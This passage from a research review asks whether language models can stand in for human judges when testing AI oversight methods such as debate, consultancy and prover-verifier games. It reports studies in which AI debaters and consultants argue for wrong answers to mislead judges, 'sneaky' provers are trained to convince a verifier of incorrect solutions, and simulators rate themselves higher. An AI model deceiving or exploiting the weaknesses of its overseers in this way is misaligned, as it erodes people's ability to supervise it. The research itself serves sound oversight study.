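More recent studies mostly rank finished chatbots rather than training methods, with a language model playing the user. They still show how well a simulated user can reproduce a human ranking.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 chatbots handle emotional conversations, such as comforting someone or refusing an angry request. Two models, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took turns playing the user and tracking the user's mood. The researchers also collected more than 4,000 judgements from people who talked to two chatbots and chose the better one. The chatbot ranking obtained with Qwen3-Max had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking, compared with 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

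Both simulators ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, but people ranked it fourth. People ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, while one simulator ranked it fourth and the other fifth. Gemini 3 Flash was second with people but eighth and tenth with the simulators. In the ratings from human votes, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 68 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a standard Elo scale, that means people would prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 60% of the time.

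Much of the correlation comes from everyone agreeing on the two weakest models. Among the eight chatbots that Qwen3-Max ranked highest, excluding itself, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.19, although correlations usually fall when only the top of a list is compared.

The two simulators agreed with each other (0.93) more closely than either agreed with people, so checking one simulator against another is no substitute for testing with people. Each simulator also favoured itself. Qwen3-Max, for example, ranked itself third, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked it eleventh. Zhu and colleagues excluded each simulator's score for itself from its correlations. Sampled conversations suggested that people cared more than the simulators did about the role a chatbot took in the conversation, and liked how Gemini treated the problem as a shared one.

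Simulated users may match human ratings more closely when they have more information about the people they replace. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared human and simulated ratings of nine chatbots. The correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents when the simulator was given a profile of each user's knowledge and writing style. But GPT-4o had built those profiles from the real users' conversations, so the researchers had to run the human study before the better simulation.

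A more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not reliably behave more like people. The simulated customers were too cooperative, which overstated the service agent's success. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. This error could reverse the ranking of two training methods if one helps mainly with moderately difficult tasks and the other with hard ones.

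Even a realistic simulator may rank systems badly. *SimEval-IR* (2026) reports correlations with a magnitude of only about 0.4 between how closely simulated users of a search engine resembled real ones and how well they ranked search systems. Individual people can also be unreliable. In *NormasTCU* (2026), rankings of 15 search systems based on language models' labels had a Kendall's τ of 0.79 to 0.87 with the reference ranking on one measure. One human annotator's labels moved the third-best system to ninth, perhaps partly because that person had judged fewer documents.

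*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the results most relevant to non-experts. It compared a simulated user, which tracks the concepts it has understood, with people in 705 conversations. Some participants used one chatbot with three teaching strategies, and others used three different chatbots. Where people showed a clear difference between two options, the simulator ranked the two in the same order 73% of the time in mathematics and 74% on specialist questions. It did somewhat better at ranking strategies (29 of 37 comparisons) than at ranking chatbots (24 of 35).

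Agreement was highest for novices, at 13 of 13 comparisons in mathematics and 10 of 12 on specialist questions. For people with intermediate knowledge of mathematics, it was no better than chance. These counts overstate the evidence because they include the same pair of options several times, once for each measure of quality. The novices were learning from the chatbot and rating the experience, which is easier than deciding whether a more capable system's answer is correct.

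## Debate when the judge lacks information or skill

AlpacaFarm's annotators were well able to judge the answers they compared. Debate experiments put the judge at a disadvantage, so they are a closer test of whether a model can replace a non-expert. Researchers either hide a text that the debaters can read, or show the judge everything but choose one that is less capable than the debaters. Both people and models have judged debates over hidden texts, but when the judge lacks only skill, the main studies have used only model judges.

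### People judging arguments about a story

Most of the experiments with people use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers favour its science-fiction stories, typically about 5,000 words, because general knowledge doesn't help much with an invented plot. They keep only the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer for each question, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

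The first results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers, supporting each argument with up to three short quotations. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story. On the largest group of questions, they got 68.0% right with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the quotations, and 71.7% when they had the arguments as well, so the quotations helped but the arguments did not. Of 91 workers surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

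*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments because the writers had not previously responded to each other. The judges were the better half of a pilot group, 16 people, and had five minutes for each judgement. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly when given the story and quotations, and 72.2% when also given the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

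Michael and colleagues got a positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges decided when to end each session. They were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04), and the researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%.

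These results are compatible because the baselines differ. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add when the judge already has quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues measured what an opponent adds to a single expert who may be lying. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent can quote that evidence, which helps the judge even if the opponent's arguments add little.

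The gain also depended on who was debating. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving the judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled judges 40% of the time.

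### People and GPT-4-Turbo as judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues came close to a matched experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They again used stories from QuALITY, with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant. At each turn the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, picked the most persuasive one. A program marked which quotations came from the story. Sessions lasted three rounds, with the same total word limit for debate and consultancy.

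In the human arm, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The researchers had selected these judges from 30 candidates for agreeing with one another and explaining their answers well. The main judge in the model arm was GPT-4-Turbo without access to the story, so it was as capable as the debaters and lacked only information.

| | People (%) | GPT-4-Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60 | 48 |
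| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |
| Gain from consultancy over no help | +18 | +6 |
| Gain from debate over no help | +28 | +28 |
| Gain from debate over consultancy | +10 | +22 |

In both arms, debate came first, consultancy second and no help last, and all the gains have the same sign. Spearman's correlation is therefore 1, and a researcher who trusted the model arm would have chosen the best method for people. But three conditions fall in the same order by chance one time in six, and a judge with no help and no access to the story was always likely to come last, so only the comparison between debate and consultancy is informative. With 47 questions, each of the model's scores has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, but debate also beat consultancy for every model judge on a set of 400 questions.

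The arms agree less on the size of the gains. Debate's lead over consultancy was more than twice as large with GPT-4-Turbo as with people, mainly because the model did so badly in consultancy. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that this judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. Combined with an accuracy of 54%, this implies that it accepted about 94% of the right answers and 86% of the wrong ones. People, by contrast, mostly failed to extract the key evidence, which happened in 74% of the consultancies they got wrong. They had gone along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence in only 14%.

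The way the consultant chose its arguments may have widened the gap. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive of the 16 versions, so the arguments suited the model judge better than they suited people. Choosing from more versions made consultants more convincing, especially when they were wrong, and lowered the model judge's accuracy.

A less gullible model judge gives a result closer to the human one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a judge trained to give well-calibrated probabilities and reports that debate beat ordinary consultancy by 9 points on both easy and hard questions, close to the 10 points that Khan and colleagues found with human judges. The two studies used different debaters, so the match may be partly luck. Most of the gain in the 2024 study came from hearing both sides. When the judge read a separate consultancy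 for each answer, debate's lead shrank to 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones.

Khan and colleagues also report several smaller comparisons that show where the model judge was a good guide to people and where it was not:

- Combining several judgements of the same question helped people in both debate and consultancy. A majority vote among repeated GPT-4-Turbo judgements raised accuracy by 4 points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Several people can correct one another's mistakes, but repeated samples from one model tend to share them.
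- Letting the judge ask questions during a debate made no difference to people's accuracy and lowered the models' accuracy.
- Model judges rated GPT-4-Turbo the most persuasive debater, with Claude 2.1 somewhat behind and GPT-3.5 much further behind. People also found GPT-4-Turbo the most persuasive, but the other two gave them very similar results.
- GPT-4-Turbo did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Khan and colleagues did not test this with people, but 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations, and Parrish and colleagues' crowdworkers did no better with arguments than without them.

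Results with human judges also depended on the set-up. Khan and colleagues' first human trial, run before they introduced the choice among 16 arguments, used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues. Debate beat consultancy in that trial, whereas Michael and colleagues had found no difference. The two studies used different prompts, judges and rules for ending a session, so when human and model judges in separate studies get different results, the type of judge may not be the cause.

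### Judges that see everything but are less capable

Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to put it at a disadvantage, but a future AI system will also be better at reasoning than its supervisors. In early tests, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate exam questions with Claude 2 as the judge. Claude 2 was a weaker model but could see everything the debaters saw. It did no better with the debates than it did alone, and the researchers suspected that it was too weak to weigh the arguments.

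Kenton and colleagues tested this more broadly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, was the debater and consultant. It also served as a judge, as did three weaker models. In three of the nine tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge could see everything the debaters could.

Debate beat consultancy overall, but whether it beat no help depended on the task and the judge. With a hidden article, it helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

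- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than when it answered alone.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, did worse with debate.

A researcher could therefore conclude that debate helps, harms or makes no difference, depending on which model they used in place of human judges. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most relevant judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was not at a disadvantage.

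Debate's lead over consultancy also depended on having consultants defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues looked at the cases in which the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the hidden-article tasks, that answer was right 88% of the time, so judges did well by believing it, and consultancy beat debate. Debate was still better at exposing the stronger model's wrong answers. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues let the consultant choose its answer in their tests with human judges, so their results do not show which method would win with people under that more realistic rule.

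The model and human judges also made different kinds of mistakes. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic problems that their best model judge got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. Often the honest debater had identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't act on it. Among the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, only 2% involved an invalid leap of logic by the judge, while 67% involved a poor choice of quotations by the honest debater. This shows that story questions rarely test a judge's reasoning, but the tasks were too different to show that people reason better than the model.

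### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge that has all the information. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether the solution is correct and explains why. Neither copy has to defend a position it considers wrong. A weaker model then judges the solution. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

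The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.44.

The table shows how many problems each model could solve alone, the gain from debate over consultancy, and how often the judge checked the solution for itself. The last two columns cover only correct verdicts, and for the programming problems they come from a sample.

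| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (%) | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61 / 29 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63 / 13 | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74 / 65 | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68 / 59 | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
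| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65 / 52 | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B and its judge fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy.

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which judge-debater pairings benefited from debate. Qwen3.5-35B solved about 9 percentage points fewer problems than its debater and gained a lot, while Qwen3-4B solved 13 points fewer than its debater and gained nothing. According to Elasky and colleagues, for debate to help, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the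 critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, and the judge checked less once a critic was involved.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a problem on which a critic changed the judge's verdict. A program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program only ruled out totals below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

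In the other example, the critic correctly warned gpt-oss-20B that a program failed when n was 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special case for 0, which the program did not have, and confidently dismissed the objection. The critic had supplied the information the judge needed, so a better critic would not have fixed this mistake.

This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. In each pairing, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment cannot show whether one matters more. Both puzzle pairings benefited and two of the three code pairings did not, so the type of task may also have affected the results. In the pairings that benefited, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge copied the critic. The record of checking suggests that the judge did more than copy, but a judge that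 only copied would accept whatever a dishonest critic claimed.

### What a stand-in would have to match

Suppose a researcher uses a small model to test whether a critic would help non-programmers judge code. The test would find that a critic helps if the model is Qwen3.5-35B, but not if it is gpt-oss-20B, and neither result would show which model the non-programmers resemble. If Elasky and colleagues are right about why debate helps, a model's result should carry over to people only when the model's disadvantage is similar to theirs in kind and size, and it checks claims about as often as they do.

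Studies of debate with human judges have covered only some kinds of disadvantage. The judges in Parrish et al. had too little time to read the story, and those in Michael et al. and Khan et al. could not read it at all. None of these studies gave judges all the information and tested whether debate made up for a lack of skill. The agreement between people and GPT-4-Turbo on story questions is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on questions about code or logic.

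On story questions, people without help were right 60% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 48%, although the human figure comes from a separate trial with 24 questions. With the whole story, GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5%, and Khan and colleagues expected people to score at least 89%. Debate added 28 points for both people and the model. That closed nearly all of the gap between accuracy without help and accuracy with the whole story for people, but only a little over 60% of it for the model.

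For code and logic, the relevant figure is how well people can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones without a critic, which none of these studies measured. Researchers could measure it without a debate by showing people the proposed solutions, asking which are correct, and comparing their score with the critic's. If the critic did no better than the people, Elasky and colleagues' account predicts that debate would not help the people.

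The evidence on how often people check claims is indirect. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the debates that judges got wrong. Khan and colleagues reported an inattentive judge in 25% of such debates. Neither figure is comparable with that of Elasky and colleagues, who counted checks among correct verdicts. Judges in story debates also have little to check, because software confirms the quotations and the rest of the story is hidden.

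The habit of checking may also determine how many rounds a debate needs. In the pairings that benefited, Elasky and colleagues' judges reached the same verdict from the opening statements alone 94% to 99% of the time, so a researcher might drop the later rounds to save money. Results with human judges are mixed. Counter-arguments did not help Parrish and colleagues' judges, but Michael and colleagues' judges had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other, in a quarter of the debates they got wrong.

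A study with human judges could test the explanation by recording whether each person traces a counterexample or works through a disputed step. If the explanation is right, debate should help the people who do this much more than it helps those who only weigh how convincing each side sounds. If both groups gained equally, a model's tendency to check arguments would be a poor guide to whether it can stand in for human judges.

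## Debate when the judge holds a false belief

In the story and coding experiments, the judge lacked information or skill. A supervisor may also start with a false belief about the subject. If a judge believes that masks never work, for example, a capable AI system could win a debate about masks by appealing to that belief.

Models are hard to use in place of people who hold false beliefs, because they have usually learned the right answer in training. Researchers have therefore tried to give models false beliefs by writing them into the prompt. Two teams have tested debate with both human judges who held false beliefs and model judges that were given them.

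### Views on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Both groups judged claims such as "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread." OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reliable and unreliable websites. The judges answered before and after each three-round session, and could ask questions during it.

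Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' figure could be due to chance. Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy because they abandoned correct answers 60% of the time when the consultant argued against them, compared with 39% for sceptics.

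The design of the comparison somewhat favours debate, because the researchers ran the consultancies first and then chose 51 of the 68 people for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. In the published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people also judged claims about climate change, and debate's lead ranged from 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

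Model judges with no induced beliefs were about as accurate as people after a COVID-19 debate. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 70.7%. Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy for every type of judge, but the difference was 19 points for Qwen and 10 for people.

The team then gave GPT-4o personas copied from the human judges, including their age, politics and answers to a survey about COVID-19. This raised its accuracy after debate to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona. Rahman and colleagues see this improvement as a reason to use such judges as supervisors. But it makes GPT-4o a worse stand-in for human judges, because its accuracy was closer to theirs without a persona.

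Personas did not bring the models' verdicts after debate closer to those of human judges either. Models agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of debates without personas and 66.1% with them. If the models' mistakes were independent of the humans', their accuracy would lead them to agree on about 58% of debates without personas and 61% with them. Personas therefore roughly halved the agreement beyond that level, from about 10 percentage points to 5. In consultancy, however, they raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

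### People and eight models on the same questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came closer to a matched experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical topics unfamiliar to most people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The judges, 507 people and eight models, chose a statement before and after the session.

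Each topic also had a true and a false general belief. For supersonic aircraft, the false belief was that nobody had built one that flew reliably. A person who believed this was more likely to accept that the United States had only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when in fact it had banned such flights. About half of the people held the true general belief about their topic and half the false one.

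Each person took part in one of five conditions:

- a consultancy
- a debate, followed by the same question as before
- a debate, followed by a different question on the same topic
- a debate, followed by a discussion with other people
- a debate, followed by a discussion with two models

The researchers also formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and worked out how each group would have voted, both with equal votes and with votes weighted by confidence.

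The models judged the debates both with and without an induced belief. To induce a belief, the prompt told them to hold the true general belief in half of those runs and the false one in the other half.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it near 50% (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debater, had induced beliefs, its accuracy went from 52.3% to 50.8% with debate. The paper's title refers to this contrast between people and the model, but the other large models gave mixed results.

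The table covers judges who answered the same question before and after a debate. Carro and colleagues report how many judges changed their answer from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The last two columns convert those figures into shares of the answers that were wrong or right at the start.

| Judge | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers abandoned (%) |
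|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate only | 41.3 | 57.6 | +16.3 | 35 | 11 |
| *Models without induced beliefs* | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | −6.3 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | +5.6 | 43 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | −1.5 | 30 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | +3.0 | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | −0.5 | 63 | 6 |
| *Models with induced beliefs* | | | | | |
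| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3 | 50.8 | −1.5 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5 | 52.5 | +1.0 | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 60.9 | +7.1 | 31 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5 | 53.8 | +1.3 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3 | 60.1 | +9.8 | 23 | 4 |

Three of these model gains are statistically significant: GPT-5.2's without induced beliefs, and GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's with induced beliefs. The conclusion about debate therefore depends on which model stands in for the human judge, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' study.

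Without induced beliefs, all three small open models became less accurate after debate. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, although only Gemma's fall was significant. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps only judges above a certain capability level.

Much of the decline came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. A researcher who tested only one order would have found either a clear gain from debate or a steep drop in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

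### Whether the human gain is really larger

Carro and colleagues tested whether each type of judge improved, but they report no test, in the paper or its appendices, of whether people improved more than the models did. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not establish that the gains differ. GPT-5.2's 5.6-point gain was significant, for example, while one human group's 11.0-point gain was not. A matched experiment has to test the difference between the gains directly.

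A rough calculation from the published figures, treating all judgements as independent, supports part of the contrast between human and model judges. The human gain of 16.3 points exceeds the result for Claude Sonnet 4 with induced beliefs by about 18 points, with a standard error of about 5, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The human gain exceeds Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 6.5 points, also with a standard error of about 5, so those two gains may not differ at all.

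The debate-only group's gain of 16.3 points is also the highest of three. The people who later took part in discussions had first read a debate and answered again on their own, as the debate-only group did. Before the discussions, accuracy rose by 11.0 points among those who would talk to other people and by 3.8 points among those who would talk to models. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That gain of 10.2 points is still well above Claude Sonnet 4's result but about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

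The debate-only group probably gained most because it started lowest. Its members with false general beliefs chose the right statement only 20% of the time before the debate, compared with 30% to 38% in the other four conditions. If some of those wrong answers were unlucky guesses, a second attempt would have improved the score even without a debate, and the experiment had no group that simply answered twice for comparison.

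In one condition, people and models judged the same debates before discussing them with each other. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one with the true belief and one with the false. The models' combined accuracy rose 12.8 points, from 52.9% to 65.7%, while the people's rose 3.8 points. The difference between the two gains could be due to chance, but it goes against the paper's title.

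### Unequal starting accuracy

Without induced beliefs, the large models were right at least 85% of the time before the debate, while the debate-only group was right 41% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore gain at most 15 points, and it had many more right answers to lose.

Two judges can respond to debates in the same way, yet one gains accuracy and the other loses it because their initial accuracy differs. The people in the debate-only group corrected 35% of their wrong answers and abandoned 11% of their right ones. They started at 41.3% accuracy, so these changes added about 20.7 points and removed 4.3, a gain of about 16. If they had started at Claude's 85.3%, the same rates would have added 5.2 points and removed 9.0, a loss of nearly 4, and debate would have appeared to harm people too.

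This calculation assumes that the rates would stay the same, but they might not, because the few questions that a well-informed judge gets wrong may be unusually hard. The rates still allow a fairer comparison than the gains. Without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did, and abandoned a smaller share of their right answers. GPT-4o corrected about the same share of its mistakes as people did and abandoned a smaller share of its right answers. Only Claude Sonnet 4 was clearly worse than people at correcting mistakes. These rates are imprecise, since each model had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct.

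Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it tells judges something they don't know. The facts about exascale computers or mirror-image molecules were new to most people but were probably in the models' training data. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model judge could not have known the hidden story, and debate helped it a great deal. So although the new study gave people and models the same questions, the models probably had less to learn from the debates.

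### How induced beliefs differ from real ones

Inducing beliefs brought the models' average starting accuracy down to about 50%, close to the human figure, but accuracy varied widely with the belief induced. Claude Sonnet 4 began at 91% when told to hold the true general belief and 13% when told to hold the false one. The gap was smaller for people in the debate-only group, who began at 62% with true beliefs and 20% with false ones. Across the whole study, people's general beliefs matched their specific answers 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models with induced beliefs. People evidently held their beliefs more loosely, or had not worked out what followed from them.

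Debate raised the accuracy of people with false beliefs from 20% to 44%. With a false belief, Claude's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%, but both models became more accurate when they had the true belief. In these two models, debate strengthened whichever belief the prompt had assigned. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like people and improved with either belief, although Gemini with a false belief still reached only 20%.

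The wording of the prompt may explain some of this. It told the judge to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions" and not to rely on general knowledge, but it also allowed the judge to change its mind if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the instruction to keep that perspective, regardless of how it judged the arguments. Nobody told the human judges to defend their beliefs. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt's instructions may have conflicted.

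Consultancy lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 2.5 points among people and 3.5 points for Claude with induced beliefs, but apparently for different reasons. People lost two or three points whether their belief was true or false. Claude tended to go along with the consultant, so its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. After the session, people's average confidence had risen from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, while Claude's had fallen from 85 to 79.

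Stronger ways of inducing beliefs did not make the small open models more like people. The researchers added demographic personas to the prompt and adjusted the models' internal activity to keep it close to that of a chosen character, such as someone afraid of flying. Debate did not significantly improve accuracy under any combination. With both techniques and a false belief in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1%.

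Inducing a false belief in a model makes it give the same wrong answer as a person who holds that belief, but doing so does not remove the facts the model has learned or reproduce how the person weighs arguments. Models and people also differ in judging style, not only in beliefs. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared human and model ratings of debate speeches and found that larger models could approximate individual people's judgements in some respects but differed substantially in their overall behaviour.

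### Ranking six protocols in both arms

Although the gains differ, the study can also be used to check whether the protocols rank similarly for people and for Claude Sonnet 4 with induced beliefs, because both were tested on six of the same protocols. Carro and colleagues did not compare the two rankings, so the ranks and correlations below are calculated here from their figures, using panels of three Claude judges for voting and discussion. Changes are relative to accuracy before the session.

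| Protocol | People, final (%) | People, change | Claude, final (%) | Claude, change | Rank, people | Rank, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote weighted by confidence | 65.3 | +19.4 | 55.3 | +2.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal vote | 62.5 | +19.4 | 53.8 | +3.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Discussion, no consensus needed | 62.2 | +10.2 | 50.0 | −1.1 | 3 | 5 |
| Debate, different question afterwards | 58.4 | +7.9 | 51.0 | −0.8 | 4 | 3 |
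| Debate, same question afterwards | 57.6 | +16.3 | 50.8 | −1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 48.8 | −2.5 | 48.0 | −3.5 | 6 | 6 |

The squared rank differences add up to 6, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 36 ÷ 210, or about 0.83. Kendall's τ is 0.73, because the two rankings put 13 of the 15 pairs of arms in the same order. A researcher who relied on Claude would have picked weighted voting, which was also best for people.

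Two unrelated rankings of six methods would match this well about 3% of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence because the six results are not independent. The two voting protocols use the same judges within each arm, and the human voters came from the debate and discussion groups. Voting also has a built-in advantage among people. If three independent judges are each right 58.6% of the time, as people were after reading a debate, their majority is right about 63% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%.

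Most of the differences are also within the margin of error. The human results have standard errors of roughly 4 to 6 points, so even the 16.5-point gap between weighted voting and consultancy is only about twice its standard error. In the Claude arm, the three protocols in the middle of the table are within about one point of each other, and their order could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

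The discussion protocol differed slightly between the two arms. Two to four people chatted for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, while three copies of Claude exchanged written arguments over three rounds. The copies tended to conform, with those in the minority after the debate changing their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Panels of different models ended discussion at 63.1%, partly because they started higher. Using that result would move discussion from fifth to first in the model arm and, by coincidence, leave the correlation at 0.83.

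Weighted voting depends on confident judges being right more often. This was true of people, whose accuracy after debate was 61% overall and 74% among those with a confidence of at least 75. Claude's confidence instead followed the belief it was assigned, so when that belief was false, it was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The protocol still came first in both the human and Claude arms, although confident judges were reliably more accurate only in the human arm.

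The gains match much less closely between the two arms. Five of the six protocols improved people's accuracy, but only the two voting protocols improved Claude's. Consultancy improved neither, so the direction of the change matches for only three of the six protocols.

The correlation does not reflect this because the judges' unaided answers are not among the ranked methods. Before any session, people averaged 49.3% accuracy and Claude about 52%. If "no help" is added as a seventh method, it ranks sixth for people and third for Claude, and Spearman's correlation falls to 0.68. A researcher who used Claude to discard every method that did worse than no help would have kept the best protocol for people but lost debate and discussion, which both appeared to help people.

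## Methods developed against a model and then tried on people

In the debate experiments described so far, researchers mostly chose the methods in advance and compared how well different judges did with them. A harder test of whether a small model can stand in for people is to train a system to do well with that model, often over thousands of steps, and then check whether people benefit. If people share the small model's weaknesses, a system that learns to exploit those weaknesses may fool people too.

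### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to make a model's solutions to school mathematics problems easy to check, a property they call legibility. During training, they had a large model, the prover, write solutions for a small model, the verifier, instead of asking people for feedback. They hoped that solutions the small model could check would also be easier for people to check.

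Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the prover's. The prover plays two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it. Training runs in rounds:

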